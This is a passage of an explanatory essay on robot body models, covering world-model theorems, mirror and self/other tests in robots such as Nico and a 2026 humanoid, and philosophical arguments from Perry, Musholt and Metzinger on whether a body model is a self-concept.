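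*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether real agents are ever competent at all goals. It considers deterministic agents that base each choice only on the goal and the current state. If such an agent is suboptimal, then for any failure rate below 1, there is some sufficiently deep goal at which it does worse than that rate allows. The original theorem still holds because it sets a maximum goal depth, but these suboptimal agents cannot meet such a guarantee at all depths.

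Lu and colleagues therefore consider each transition separately. If an agent does well on goals that depend on a particular transition, it must contain an accurate estimate of that transition's probability, even if it does badly on other goals. For the worn motor, with n = 100 and a failure rate of 0.1, their formula gives a maximum error of about 0.03 instead of 0.07. This suggests that a robot's body model may be more accurate for some parts than others. A robot that walks well might have accurate information about its knees and very little about its wrists.

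### When the body might have changed

These results assume that the environment's probabilities stay fixed, which is not true for a robot that may lose a leg. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that case, with an agent that has to infer from experience which of several possible environments it is in.

Suppose the motor in the one-jointed arm may be wired normally or in reverse, and the robot has to raise the arm from the middle of its range. A positive command raises the arm with one wiring and lowers it with the other, so the robot can't choose the right command from the arm's current position alone. If the robot does well with both wirings, its memory must contain something that distinguishes them.

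Yamin and colleagues prove that if an agent is close enough to optimal in two environments, the contents of its memory at certain shared states must differ statistically between them. The result holds for a shared state if every near-optimal agent has at least a certain minimum chance of reaching it, and if the good actions there are completely different in the two environments and clearly better than the rest. The proof doesn't assume that the agent has an explicit estimate of the environment, so it also covers controllers such as LocoFormer, whose internal states separated into clusters for different bodies.

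The memory only needs to distinguish bodies that call for different actions. If a push works 70% of the time with one motor and 90% with another, and pushing is right in both cases, the robot can treat the two motors alike. Rapid Motor Adaptation also takes advantage of not having to distinguish every body.

In a second theorem, Yamin and colleagues show that an outsider could decode the environment's local dynamics from the agent's memory. But they assume that the memory already contains enough information to predict the results of single actions, which is most of what a dynamics model does.

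### The body as part of the environment

In all these frameworks, the agent is whatever chooses the actions, and the environment is whatever responds to them. A motor that receives commands from a controller is therefore part of the environment, so the theorems can imply that a capable robot contains information about its own body. In the one-jointed arm, the recovered probability of 0.7 describes the robot's motor.

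But the theorems don't imply that the robot represents the motor as its own. The same two states and two actions could describe a drawbridge that the robot raises with an unreliable switch. If the switch works 70% of the time, the bets, the proof and the recovered number are all the same. So the robot may contain the number 0.7 without any information about whether that number describes an arm or a bridge.

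The recovered probabilities are not a model of the controller either. An outsider infers them from the controller's choices, but they predict only what will happen if the robot pushes, not whether it will push. Likewise, in the 2022 experiments, the dynamics model received each command from the controller and predicted only the result.

This division is standard. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, assumes a fixed body for simplicity and suggests adding a variable when the body can vary. That variable would cover differences in sensors and motors but would not model how the agent chooses its actions.

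In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), agents predict a universe that includes themselves and their own learning, and they can be uncertain about both. The main reason for including themselves is that other agents form beliefs about what this agent will do, so it can predict them better if it also models itself. However, the paper specifies this self-prediction in the agent's design and does not derive it from the demands of controlling a body. An argument that those demands also produce a model of the controller would have to give a reason for the controller to predict its own choices, and the theorems about world models do not provide one.

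## How does a robot tell its own body from another?

When a robot learns its shape from camera images, its program must identify which part of each image shows the robot. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, the robot was the only body in view, so the programs did not have to tell it apart from others. If a person in dark clothes had stood next to the black robot arm that Hu and colleagues used, the training data would have included the person's outline too.

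People could help a robot find its own body by labeling it in each image or describing its appearance to the program. *Robot in the mirror* (Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes two strategies that earlier robots used instead. Some looked for whatever was always in view, which could fail if another robot was bolted to the next bench. Others looked for whatever moved when their own motors did.

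### Movement that matches the motors

Nico is a humanoid upper body with the proportions of a one-year-old child. Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, gave Nico's program three possible explanations for each object in the camera image: the robot's own arm, another person, or something inanimate. Nico moved its arm at random for four minutes, and the program learned that the arm appeared to move 73% of the time when the motors were running and 11% when they were not. Inanimate objects appeared to move 2% of the time.

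For another person, the program reused Nico's own numbers but treated the "motors" as hidden. If we assume that a person is active half the time, they appear to move 42% of the time, whatever Nico is doing. (The real program also allowed for the fact that a moving person tends to keep moving.) This gives the following probabilities:

| Nico's motors | Object | If it is Nico's arm | If it is a person | If it is inanimate |
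|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | moves | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Running | stays still | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Off | moves | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Off | stays still | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

The program multiplies the probabilities for successive moments. Suppose an object moves at three moments when the motors are running and stays still at three when they are off. The probability of this pattern is 0.27 if the object is Nico's arm, 0.014 if it is a person and less than 0.00001 if it is something inanimate. The program started with probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80% for these three explanations. After the six moments, the probability that the object is Nico's arm has risen from 10% to about 95%.

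In all 20 runs of Gold and Scassellati's experiment, the program classified Nico's mirror image as "self" after one complete arm movement and classified Gold as another person, whether he was sitting almost still or juggling. Scassellati calls the method "this dumb simple algorithm" in Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot*.

Nico's program used only whether something moved, but *Robot self/other distinction* (Lanillos, Pages and Cheng, 2020) also used where it moved. The robot waved its hand at irregular intervals in front of a mirror, and a network learned to predict the hand's place in the image from the joint angles. After about ten seconds of learning, the predictions were good enough to count as evidence that the robot was causing the movement. The robot recognized itself in all 100 trials, ten at each of ten positions. When it faced a similar robot that made the same movements at different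 times, the network couldn't learn to predict the other robot's hand, so the program classified that robot as "other".

In *BrainCog* (2022), three identical-looking robots moved their arms in front of a mirror at the same time. Since they couldn't rely on appearance, each identified its own reflection by comparing the movement it predicted with the movements it saw.

### What does passing a mirror test show?

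The psychologist Gordon Gallup's original mirror test, from 1970, requires more than this. Gallup gave a chimpanzee ten days to get used to a mirror, then put red dye on its eyebrow and ear while it was unconscious. When the chimpanzee saw its reflection, it reached for the marks on its own head. Children pass a similar test at around 20 months, and Lanillos and colleagues mention a report that a small fish, the cleaner wrasse, has passed too.

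To pass the mirror test, an animal has to connect the reflection with its own body, notice the mark, find the same place on its real face and be motivated to touch it. Nico did only the first of these. Hoffmann and colleagues worked on the rest with another humanoid, Nao. They trained a network to reproduce images of the robot's face, so a mark showed up as a region that the network reproduced badly. This triggered a reach, which used the robot's previously learned link between places on its face and joint angles.

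Hoffmann and colleagues write that self-recognition in most earlier robots was "largely engineered". Their own robot's self-recognition was also partly engineered, since they decided that an unfamiliar patch should trigger a reach. In animal studies, researchers want the reaction to be spontaneous, and some have criticized experiments that train monkeys to produce it.

A robot that passes a mirror test shows that a certain set of steps is enough to produce the behavior. Lanillos and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that chimpanzees use the same steps. Gold and Scassellati suggest that the test may only be about adapting to a new kind of visual feedback, not self-awareness, and point out that even pigeons can be trained to use a mirror to find dots on their own bodies. Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner (2019), in *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral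 measures*, note that researchers can inspect a robot's algorithm directly, which they can't do with a brain, but that how to measure a "subjective" experience in a robot is still unclear.

### Two silhouettes and one set of joint angles

*Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, from June 2026, compares postures instead of movements. The robot is 1.32 m tall and has 29 joints, and a fixed camera stands about 1.9 m in front of it. In each frame, ready-made software outlines the robot and either a person or another robot. The program must pick the silhouette that matches the robot's joint angles and the direction the robot is facing. The researchers centered and rescaled the silhouettes and left out the robot's location so the program couldn't rely on where a body stood.

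One network turns the robot's readings into a list of 16 numbers, and another does the same for each silhouette. The program scores the similarity between the readings' list and each silhouette's list from −1 to 1, then picks the silhouette with the higher score. These scores are meaningless until the networks are trained, and the training has to work without anyone labeling the right silhouette.

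The researchers' solution, called contrastive training, relies on time. One of the two silhouettes in the current frame must fit the current readings. Silhouettes from other moments probably don't, because the robot has usually moved. For each frame, the program first turns the two similarities, s₁ and s₂, into weights:

weight of body 1 = e^(s₁/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ))

The temperature, τ, controls how strongly the weights favor the better match. Suppose the similarities are 0.62 and 0.60. At the researchers' temperature of 0.003, the first exponential is nearly 800 times the second, so the first body gets a weight of about 0.999 and the second about 0.001.

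The program then mixes the two silhouettes' lists in these proportions, which here gives almost exactly the first body's list. It does this for a batch of 32 frames and compares the robot's readings from one frame with all 32 mixtures. Training adjusts both networks to reduce

loss = −ln( e^(similarity to own frame/0.01) / sum of e^(similarity/0.01) over all 32 frames )

If the readings are equally similar to all 32 mixtures, the fraction is 1/32 and the loss is 3.47. If the similarity is 0.62 for the readings' own frame and 0.55 for the others, the fraction is 0.97 and the loss is 0.03.

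The person's posture doesn't depend on the robot's joint angles, so the person's silhouette in the current frame fits the joint readings no better than one from another frame. Because the robot's silhouette fits them better, picking the robot gives a lower loss, and the weight shifts to the robot over many frames. The method would have trouble if the person moved in step with the robot throughout training, or if the robot hardly moved.

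The temperature makes a large difference:

| Temperature | Weight of the first body in the example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.999 | 99.69% |
| 0.03 | 0.66 | 85.82% |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 68.84% |

The training used no identity labels, but the researchers needed them to measure these accuracies. A robot without labels would need another way to discover that 0.003 works best.

### Beside a person and beside an identical robot

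The researchers trained and tested the program separately in two settings. They had 25,667 real frames of the robot with a person and 9,000 simulated frames of two identical robots. These are the accuracies on frames that they kept out of training (guessing would score 50%):

| | Beside a person | Beside an identical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trained program | 99.69% | 99.50% |
| Same program with equal weights for both bodies | 75.09% | 95.78% |
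| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02% | 48.78% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.90% | 51.28% |

With a person in view, the program could have learned to pick the silhouette shaped like a robot. This would not work in the second setting, which shows two identical robots that differ only in posture. But the researchers made those frames by randomly pairing images of robots from separate simulations, so the robots never blocked each other from view or reacted to each other, as two robots working side by side would.

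The last four rows show language models that can also process images. They received the scene and the joint angles, and the researchers conclude from their scores that current models of this kind can't match particular joint angles to a visible body. LLaVA scored 77% when the robot was beside a person, but it probably relied on the robot's appearance, since its score fell to chance when the robot was beside an identical one.

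The comparison is uneven, though. The program was trained on thousands of frames showing how each joint changes this robot's outline, while the language models had no training on the task. It would be fairer to give them some worked examples first. The scores also apply only to the versions tested, and newer models may do better.

### Learning the body from the chosen silhouettes

The researchers then trained an occupancy field on the chosen silhouettes, much as Hu and colleagues did with their robot arm. Its predicted silhouettes had an overlap of 0.902 with the true ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. Training on perfectly labeled silhouettes gave the same score.

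To find out how much the choice of silhouette matters, they replaced some of the robot's silhouettes with the other body's and trained the model again:

| Correct silhouettes | Overlap |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.902 |
| 90% | 0.867 |
| 80% | 0.770 |
| 70% | 0.716 |
| 60% | 0.522 |
| 50% | 0.107 |

When a few silhouettes were wrong, the model still captured the robot's main shape, but a faint second body appeared where the other robot had stood. When half were wrong, the robot's body almost disappeared from the model.

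The collapse probably happens because training pushes each predicted pixel towards its average value in the data. If 70% of the silhouettes are correct, a pixel that the robot covers in a given posture averages at least 0.7, well above the 0.5 cutoff for counting it as filled. If only 50% are correct, the average can be as low as 0.5, so much of the body can fall below the cutoff.

The model can therefore tolerate some random mistakes. The researchers didn't test consistent mistakes, such as always choosing the person's silhouette when the robot crouches. Those could be worse, because the correct silhouettes for that posture would never outnumber the wrong ones.

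The real robot then used the model to reach for a small night-light on a table. The planner adjusted the seven joints of the left arm until the model predicted that the hand would be at the target. The robot succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts, which meant getting the center of its hand within 10 cm of the light. The average closest distance was 5.1 cm. The robot was much less precise than the arms that traced shapes to within a few millimeters, but its hand is 14 cm long and 10 cm was close enough to switch on the light.

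In a harder test, the researchers put the light behind a board with a round hole 20 cm across. The planner had to find a path that took the arm through the hole without any part of the body touching the board. The arm reached the light in 10 of 14 settings.

The robot also copied the postures of a person in a video. Across 50 postures, its body parts were an average of 3.6 cm from their targets. The robot needed physical support while it did this, because the model describes the body's shape but not its weight or balance.

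The researchers grouped the robot's joints into torso, arms and legs, calibrated the camera and supplied the software that outlined the bodies, although they write that the robot had no prior knowledge of its own shape. They also made sure that one of the two silhouettes was always the robot's. The program picks whichever silhouette fits better, so it cannot report that neither is the robot's.

### Mirrors, delays and copies

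The researchers define the self as the visible body whose appearance changes in agreement with the robot's internal state. They didn't test this definition on a mirror image, a delayed video or a robot that copies every movement. Other researchers have tried versions of these cases on robots that match movements, but not on the humanoid.

In the mirror experiments, the programs classified the reflection as "self", which agrees with the definition. For the humanoid, the result would depend on the mirror's position. If the mirror were on the wall behind the robot, with both the robot and its reflection in full view of the camera, a raised left arm would appear on the same side in both silhouettes. After centering and rescaling, the two would look very similar, and the program might pick either. If the mirror were at the robot's side, the reflection would raise the opposite arm and fit less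 well.

Nico's program could safely classify both the arm and its reflection as "self" because it was only attaching labels. The humanoid learns where its body is from the silhouettes it picks, so picking the reflection too often could lead it to model a second body behind the wall. To use a reflection, a robot needs a model of the mirror as well as of its body. In later work, Nico worked out a mirror's perspective from the reflected movements of its arm and used that perspective to locate objects. Justin Hart, who did the research with Scassellati, says in Science Illustrated's *Robot learns to recognise itself in a mirror* that this tests spatial reasoning and differs from Gallup's test.

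A robot can also use timing to recognize its own body in live video. In *Self-detection in robots*, Stoytchev (2011) put colored markers on a robot arm that started to move about 1.03 seconds after each command. A program learned this delay, then classified a marker as "self" if it usually moved between 0.78 and 1.29 seconds after a command and rarely moved at other times. When a television showed the arm live, the program classified five of the six markers on the screen as "self". It missed the sixth because the marker's color was too similar to the wall's.

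In *Toward Video-Guided Robot Behaviors* (Stoytchev, 2007), a robot used live video to guide its arm towards an object visible to it only on the screen. The paper cites an experiment in which monkeys learned a similar skill, and it was important that their video had no delay.

Stoytchev's 2011 experiments also tested a simulated second robot that copied the first. Stoytchev had only one robot, so he flipped footage of it and delayed the footage by 0.66 seconds. The markers in this footage moved about 1.7 seconds after each command, so the program classified them all as "other". It would have given the same answer for a delayed video of the robot itself. With a delay of only 0.2 seconds, the program should classify the markers as "self", because their movements would still fall within the accepted range.

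The copying robot caused more trouble while the program was still learning its own delay. The program settled on 1.36 seconds, which is between the two robots' delays.

The humanoid's program judges each frame separately, so its result for a delayed video would probably depend on how the robot was moving. While the robot moved quickly, the video would show an old posture that no longer fitted the joint angles. When the robot stopped, the video would catch up, and both silhouettes would fit. The program could reduce this problem by adding up the evidence over many frames, as Nico's did.

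A perfect copy is the hardest thing for a robot to tell from itself. When people try to copy a robot, small delays and differences distinguish them from it. Lanillos and colleagues' robot correctly classified a person who mimicked it, and Stoytchev reports that a mimic didn't fool a 2009 version of Nico's program either. Lanillos and colleagues say their robot would mistake a perfectly synchronized copy for itself, but they report no trial of this.

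If an identical robot stood beside the humanoid and copied every movement without delay, both silhouettes would fit equally well. Under the researchers' definition, both bodies would be the self, although the humanoid controls only one. More frames wouldn't help distinguish them, but the humanoid's location might. The humanoid records its location, but its program doesn't use it when choosing a silhouette.

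A robot could also use touch to tell its own body from a copy. If it had touch sensors all over its body, it would get two signals when it touched its own forearm, one from the hand and one from the forearm. If it touched the copy's forearm, it would get only the signal from the hand. However, the copy would have to be making the same reach, so it might touch the first robot at the same moment, giving it a second signal and spoiling the test.

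## Is a body model a concept of oneself as an agent?

The humanoid from June 2026 can pick its own body out of two that look the same. That might seem close to having a self-concept, or a concept of itself as an agent. But there is a good argument that a body model is something else, and that it does not turn into a self-concept by becoming more accurate:

1. A system with a self-concept represents itself as itself. Representing a thing that happens to be itself is not enough.
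2. A system can act successfully on information about itself without representing whom the information is about, as long as the information reliably comes from its own body.
3. The robots of 2006, 2022 and 2026 use their body models in this way.

The general claims about information and action come mainly from the philosopher John Perry. Whether they apply to the robots depends on what the robots' programs contain.

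### The shopper with the torn sack

Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper whose torn sack was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap, until he realized that the sack was in his own cart. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), he asks what changed in his beliefs then. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was that shopper. But it took a new belief, which he would express as "I am making a mess", to make him stop and look in his cart.

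Other descriptions of Perry can't replace "I" in explaining why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again uses "I". Even seeing himself might not make him stop. Perry imagines mirrors at the ends of the aisle, in which he sees his reflection and takes it for someone else. He would point at the man, correctly believe "he is making a mess", and speed up to catch him.

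A robot could end up in the same position. Suppose a warehouse has ten identical robots, and a ceiling camera reports that unit 7 is leaking oil. Unit 7 is sent the report and told to find the leaking robot, so it follows the trail of oil. It may have an excellent model of its own body, but it will keep driving until its program connects the name "unit 7" with the motors it controls. An engineer could make that connection with one line of code that compares the number in the report with the robot's stored number and stops the motors if they match. That line serves a small part of the function of the word "I", and it does not depend on the shape of the robot's body.

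Some philosophers doubt that action depends on an inner "I". In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (an expanded version of a 1990 article), Ruth Millikan argues that agents don't in general have to take account of the relation that a word like "I" expresses. Perry accepts much of this. In *On Knowing Who I Am* (2023), he writes that he never claimed such words were essential to thought and action, only that they are often essential to explanations. So Perry's shopper doesn't show that every agent needs a self-concept. If anything, Millikan's objection makes it easier to see how a robot could act without a self-concept.

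### Rain without a place

In "Thought without Representation" (1986), Perry describes the people of Z-land, who never travel and have no contact with anywhere else. When one of them says "it is raining", the others shut their windows. The sentence is true only if it is raining in Z-land, but no part of it stands for Z-land, and the people have no name for the place. They would need one only if they started to hear about the weather in other places.

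The readings from a robot's joints work in much the same way. A reading of 30° from the two-link arm's shoulder doesn't need to specify whose shoulder it is, because the cable to the controller carries readings only from that arm. If the cable also carried readings from the arm on the next bench, the controller would need a label to tell them apart.

In a later paper, Perry applies the idea to animals. Each of two chickens sees a kernel of corn in front of it, walks forward and pecks. They are in the same perceptual state and make the same movements, yet each chicken feeds itself, because its eyes and its beak belong to the same bird. Perry calls what an animal learns about itself this way "primitive self-knowledge" and attributes it to animals from humans to snails.

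People can have primitive self-knowledge while missing most of what we usually mean by knowing who we are. Perry's example is Elwood Fritchey, a soldier who has lost his memory and his identity tags. When a nurse brings food, Elwood can tell that he is hungry and which mouth the food should go in. But if he reads on a list that a missing soldier named Elwood Fritchey was born in Broken Bow, Nebraska, he may not realize he is reading about himself.

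The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that some simple forms of self-consciousness don't require language or concepts. He finds them in perception, proprioception (the sense of one's own posture), spatial reasoning and dealings with other people. Brook (2000), reviewing Bermúdez's book in *The Paradox of Self Consciousness*, explains that the argument is meant to avoid a circular explanation: a child must be able to think about itself as itself before it can use "I" properly, but philosophers usually explain that ability by describing how people use "I". If proprioception is already a form of self-consciousness, perhaps a robot with joint sensors and a body model has a little of it too.

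Kristina Musholt, another philosopher, disagrees in *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?*. Building on Perry, she argues that perception and bodily experience contain information that concerns the self but do not represent the self. An animal always sees the world from where it is, so representing itself as the one who sees would be an unnecessary burden. She distinguishes having a perspective from being aware of having one.

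This dispute is hard to settle for animals but easier for robots, because researchers can look at a robot's program. The two-link arm's equations have terms for lengths, angles and positions, but none for the arm's owner. The equations are still about a particular arm. If its shoulder is really at 40°, a reading of 30° is wrong about that arm and no other. Esnaola argues that some philosophers have misread Perry on this point, since something a statement doesn't mention can still be part of what makes it true.

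### Two robots exchange models

If the body models of two identical robots, each with a two-link arm, were swapped, both robots would work as before. The link lengths are the same, so the planners would compute the same postures, and nothing in either program would register the change.

Suppose that one robot had lost the last 10 cm of its forearm before the exchange. The intact robot now has a model with a 20 cm forearm, which places the hand 10 cm short of where the camera shows it. A program that corrects its model from such mismatches would lengthen the forearm in the model by 10 cm, as if the real forearm had grown. It could not identify the mismatch as the result of having another robot's model, because it has no way to represent that possibility.

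The robots in Bongard's 2009 team could share body models because nothing in a model tied it to a particular robot.

One could object that a model belongs to a robot because of how it is connected to the robot, regardless of what the model contains. On this view, the copied model becomes the second robot's own as soon as that robot's planner uses it. In *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, Metzinger (2008) proposes something similar for people. He suggests that the human self-model is special because it constantly receives signals from inside the body, such as balance, heartbeat and gut feelings, and he writes that the body is the only object of perception the brain can never get away from.

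A robot's joint sensors may anchor its body model in a similar way, though with far fewer signals. That explains well why the model is the robot's own, but it also supports Perry's point. If the wiring determines whose body the model describes, the model doesn't have to represent whose body it is.

If surgeons could exchange the body schemas of two identical twins, the twins might not notice, so the exchange doesn't reveal a weakness specific to robots either. If the surgeons also exchanged the twins' memories and plans, the twins, or at least their families, would notice, because each twin would go home to the other's house.

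### Five tests

A body model covers only a small part of the self, which philosophers and psychologists have divided in many ways. In 1988 the psychologist Ulric Neisser distinguished five kinds of self-knowledge. A body model bears mainly on the first, the ecological self, which is oneself as perceived in physical surroundings. The interpersonal self is oneself in emotional exchange with others. The extended self depends on memory and anticipation, the private self on the discovery that nobody else has one's experiences, and the conceptual self on one's theories about people in general and oneself in particular.

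In *Philosophical conceptions of the self* (2000), Gallagher uses a simpler division between a minimal self and a narrative self. The minimal self is a consciousness of oneself as the subject of the present experience, without a past or a future. The narrative self has a past and a future, and consists of the stories that a person and others tell about that person. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers have used the idea of a minimal self extensively, although some reject it.

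These distinctions suggest five things to look for in a robot:

1. It marks the body model as its own, so that it can connect information about "unit 7" or a body in a mirror with the body it controls.
2. It represents itself as the cause of some events and not others.
3. It represents its own goals and beliefs, which is more than having them.
4. It places itself among others of the same kind.
5. It represents itself as lasting through time, in a form that it can use in general reasoning.

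A robot with a full self-concept would pass all of these tests. Here is how the three robots do:

| Test | Four-legged robot (2006) | Arm (2022) | Humanoid (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks the model as its own | No | No | Partly: picks its own silhouette from two |
| Represents itself as a cause | No | No | No |
| Represents its goals and beliefs | Partly: measures disagreement among candidate bodies | No | No |
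| Places itself among others | No | No | Partly: separates its body from another |
| Reasons about itself over time | No | No | No |

The 2006 and 2022 programs contain only one robot body, so they don't have to distinguish the robot's own body from others. The humanoid does better, because it connects an image that could show anyone with joint readings that can only be its own. Perry describes a similar ability in chimpanzees and some birds, which can combine what they see in a mirror with their primitive self-knowledge and act on the combination. He takes this to involve a more sophisticated idea of themselves. But the humanoid can make the connection only for silhouettes. If it received a written report that its left knee was cracked, its program could not connect the report with its knee.

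Wittgenstein pointed out that someone who says "I think it is raining" may be wrong about the rain but not about who is thinking. People can, however, be wrong about whose movement they are watching. Gallagher describes experiments in which people without normal feeling in an arm watch a video of someone else's arm and take the movement for their own. The humanoid occasionally made the same kind of mistake in tests. But it can't mistake its joint readings for someone else's, since its program doesn't check whose they are. On Musholt's view, that mistake is impossible because the readings don't represent the self.

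Gallagher distinguishes the sense that one's body is moving from the sense that one is causing the movement. Someone who stumbles after a push from behind feels their body move but doesn't feel that they caused it. In the model he describes, the brain keeps a copy of each motor command and uses it to predict the movement before any feedback arrives. The person feels that they are causing the movement when this prediction matches their intention, and that the moving body is their own when the feedback matches. Some patients with schizophrenia seem to have trouble with the prediction, and they report that somebody else controls their movements.

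The humanoid's program uses only the feedback. If a person raised the robot's arm, the joint readings and the silhouette would change together, and the program should still pick the right body, but it would have no information about who had raised the arm. The 2022 model likewise gives the same answer for a posture whether the motors or a visitor put the arm there. The 2006 program did start from the robot's own actions, but if someone had pushed the robot during a test, the program would have looked for a body shape that explained the push. Nico arguably came closer to distinguishing between moving and being moved, since its program took account of whether its motors were running.

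All three robots had goals in the sense that their planners worked towards something, but nothing in their programs represented the fact that the robot had that goal and could have had a different one.

The 2006 program comes closest to having information about its own beliefs. It measured how much its 15 candidate bodies disagreed and used the result to choose its next action, so in a sense it took account of its own uncertainty. But it could use that information only to choose actions in this way. A robot with a self-concept could also put off a climb because it might be wrong about its leg, or tell someone that it was unsure.

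Musholt holds that explicit reference to oneself makes sense only for someone who is aware of other subjects, according to *Thinking about Oneself*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In her account, infants do not distinguish self from other at birth. They represent the distinction implicitly from about nine to twelve months and explicitly from about 14 to 18 months, and they have concepts of self and other from about age four. Gallagher puts the start of this distinction much earlier. He cites experiments in which babies less than an hour old copied facial expressions, and suggests that they must already distinguish self from non-self and treat the face they see as the same kind of thing as their own.

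The humanoid distinguishes its own body from another robot's but does nothing with the other body except reject it. Its program doesn't represent the second robot as having joint readings, a target or a view of the room. Nico's program went a little further by modeling a person as having "motors" like Nico's own, though this is still a very limited idea of another agent.

A narrative self depends on memory for particular events to last through time. Gallagher mentions a boy with brain damage who had profound amnesia, didn't understand units of time, and couldn't put together a sequence with a beginning and an end. The robots use their records of the past only to fit the body model. The 2022 program could tell that the arm no longer matched its earlier data, but it couldn't connect the damage with a job it had done last week or one it was due to do tomorrow. The humanoid's program judges each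 frame separately.

These are tests of a self-concept, not of intelligence or usefulness. A chicken or a newborn baby would probably fail most of them.

### The planner is outside the model

The robots' poor results have a common cause. The planner uses the body model but is not represented in it. In the 2006 robot, the planner proposed a sequence of movements, and a simulated body carried it out. The simulation included limbs, joints and a floor, but not the program that chose the movements.

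A robot of this kind can therefore predict what would happen if it lost a leg. The planner removes the leg from the simulated body, runs the old gait and measures how far the body gets. The robot has no similar way to predict what would happen if its processor broke.

The 2022 arm's planner found a posture in about three seconds by starting from thousands of postures at once. If half of the arm's processor failed, the planner might take six seconds, or try fewer postures and find a worse one. But the body model would still give the same distances, because it describes where the arm would be in each posture, not how the planner searches through them.

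The same goes for a change of goal. Suppose someone tells the arm to reach for a bottle instead of a cup. The body model can be used to check whether a given posture would touch the bottle, but not to predict that the arm will now try to touch it. An engineer could find out what the arm would do by running the planner on the new target. The robot could do this too, but it would need an extra program with a controller model, one that used the planner to predict the planner's own choices.

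Making the body model more complete doesn't close this gap. Suppose a robot carries its computer in a box on its back. A good occupancy field would include the box, and the planner would avoid hitting it against a shelf, just as it would an elbow. But if every route to the target involved crushing either the elbow or the box, nothing in the body model would favor sparing the box, because the model represents it as a filled region and not as the place where the planning happens.

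### The anvil problem

The best-known illustration of this gap is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Nobody could build it, because its calculations would require unlimited computing power.

After each action, AIXI receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses about the world are computer programs that take its actions as input and produce observations and rewards as output. It discards the programs that don't fit its experience so far and weights each remaining program by 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program counts four times as much as a 12-bit one. AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected total reward under these weights.

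In a thought experiment, AIXI runs on a computer and controls a robot arm that is holding an anvil above that computer. It gets a small reward for letting go. If AIXI has seen anvils flatten other boxes, it can predict that the computer will be flattened too. But the calculation that chooses its actions is not part of the world it models. Its hypotheses treat its actions as inputs from outside the world and predict how the world responds. AIXI can therefore expect to see the flattened computer and to keep choosing actions afterward.

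Experience wouldn't correct the mistake, because a destroyed agent gets no more observations. AIXI could learn to avoid knocks to the computer if small ones had lowered its rewards, and its designers could also punish it for holding anvils in that corner. But it would then avoid the anvil for the same reason it avoids any other unrewarding event, without representing that its choices depend on the computer.

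The comparison with real robots is limited because AIXI models everything it can observe, while the robots model little besides their bodies, and because an engineer can forbid a robot to damage its processor. But AIXI shows that the gap between a body model and a concept of oneself as an agent doesn't come from a shortage of data or computing power. An agent with unlimited amounts of both could model its arm perfectly and still leave itself out of the model.

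### Metzinger's "decisive first step"

Metzinger sees more in the 2006 robot. His theory starts from the claim that selves don't exist. In *Précis*, a summary of his book *Being No One*, Metzinger (2005) writes that what people call the self is the content of a self-model that its owner can't recognize as a model. A robot can have a self-model without a soul or an inner observer, so the 2006 robot is a natural example for him.

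Metzinger concludes from the robot that a system doesn't have to be alive to have a self-model, and that the self-model can be entirely unconscious. He also concludes that self-models don't depend on language and probably began as a way of organizing movement. A self-model lets a system control its body as a whole, which he calls "the decisive first step towards becoming an autonomous agent".

Without a body model, the 2006 robot's program had eight motors to command and no way to predict what they would do together. With a model, it could compare whole gaits and choose one based on how far it was likely to move the robot. Choosing an action for its predicted effect is a large part of what we mean by agency, even if the agent doesn't represent itself as choosing. It is harder to defend calling the body model "decisive", because some of the robots that adapt best to damage have no separate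 body model, though their controllers may carry similar information.

Metzinger also argues that a self-model introduces a border between self and world, so that a system can treat some information as being about itself. The 2022 arm's body model draws a border by sorting every point in space into filled or empty. The planner also treats the two sides differently, because it can move the body by changing the joint angles but has to treat the obstacles as fixed. This may be the best reason to think that a body model contains the beginnings of a self. But the planner would treat a remote-controlled crane the same way, so the border doesn't show that the body is the system's own, just as the probabilities could describe either an arm or a drawbridge.

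In Metzinger's account, tool use makes this border less clear. When macaques learn to pull in food with a rake, their brains begin to represent the rake as part of the hand. He suggests that this may be how an animal first begins to simulate itself as directed at a goal. The 2022 arm's program did something comparable when it added the plastic stick to its body model, but the model then represented a longer arm, not an arm reaching for something.

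That further ability is important in Metzinger's own theory, where a full first-person perspective requires a model of oneself as currently related to something, such as looking at a book or deciding to get some juice. He speculates that humans differ from chimpanzees partly because humans can represent themselves as directed at a goal. So even Metzinger, who is generous about what counts as a self-model, doesn't credit the 2006 robot with a concept of itself as an agent.

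### What Lipson means by self-awareness

Lipson's claims go further than Metzinger's, at least in their wording. In Columbia Engineering's announcement of the 2022 arm, he called self-modeling "a primitive form of self-awareness," reasoning that a robot, animal or human with an accurate self-model can function better and make better decisions, which gives it an evolutionary advantage.

This is a reason to think self-models are useful, but so are accurate maps of the surroundings, and nobody calls those self-awareness. Boyuan Chen, who led the work, made a more direct argument in the same announcement. He asked people to close their eyes and imagine how their body would move if they stretched out their arms. Somewhere in the brain, he said, there is "a notion of self" by which we know what volume we occupy.

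The exercise shows that people have a body model, but it also requires them to understand the request, apply it to themselves and imagine an action without carrying it out. Only the last of these has a counterpart in the 2022 arm, which predicts where its body would be.

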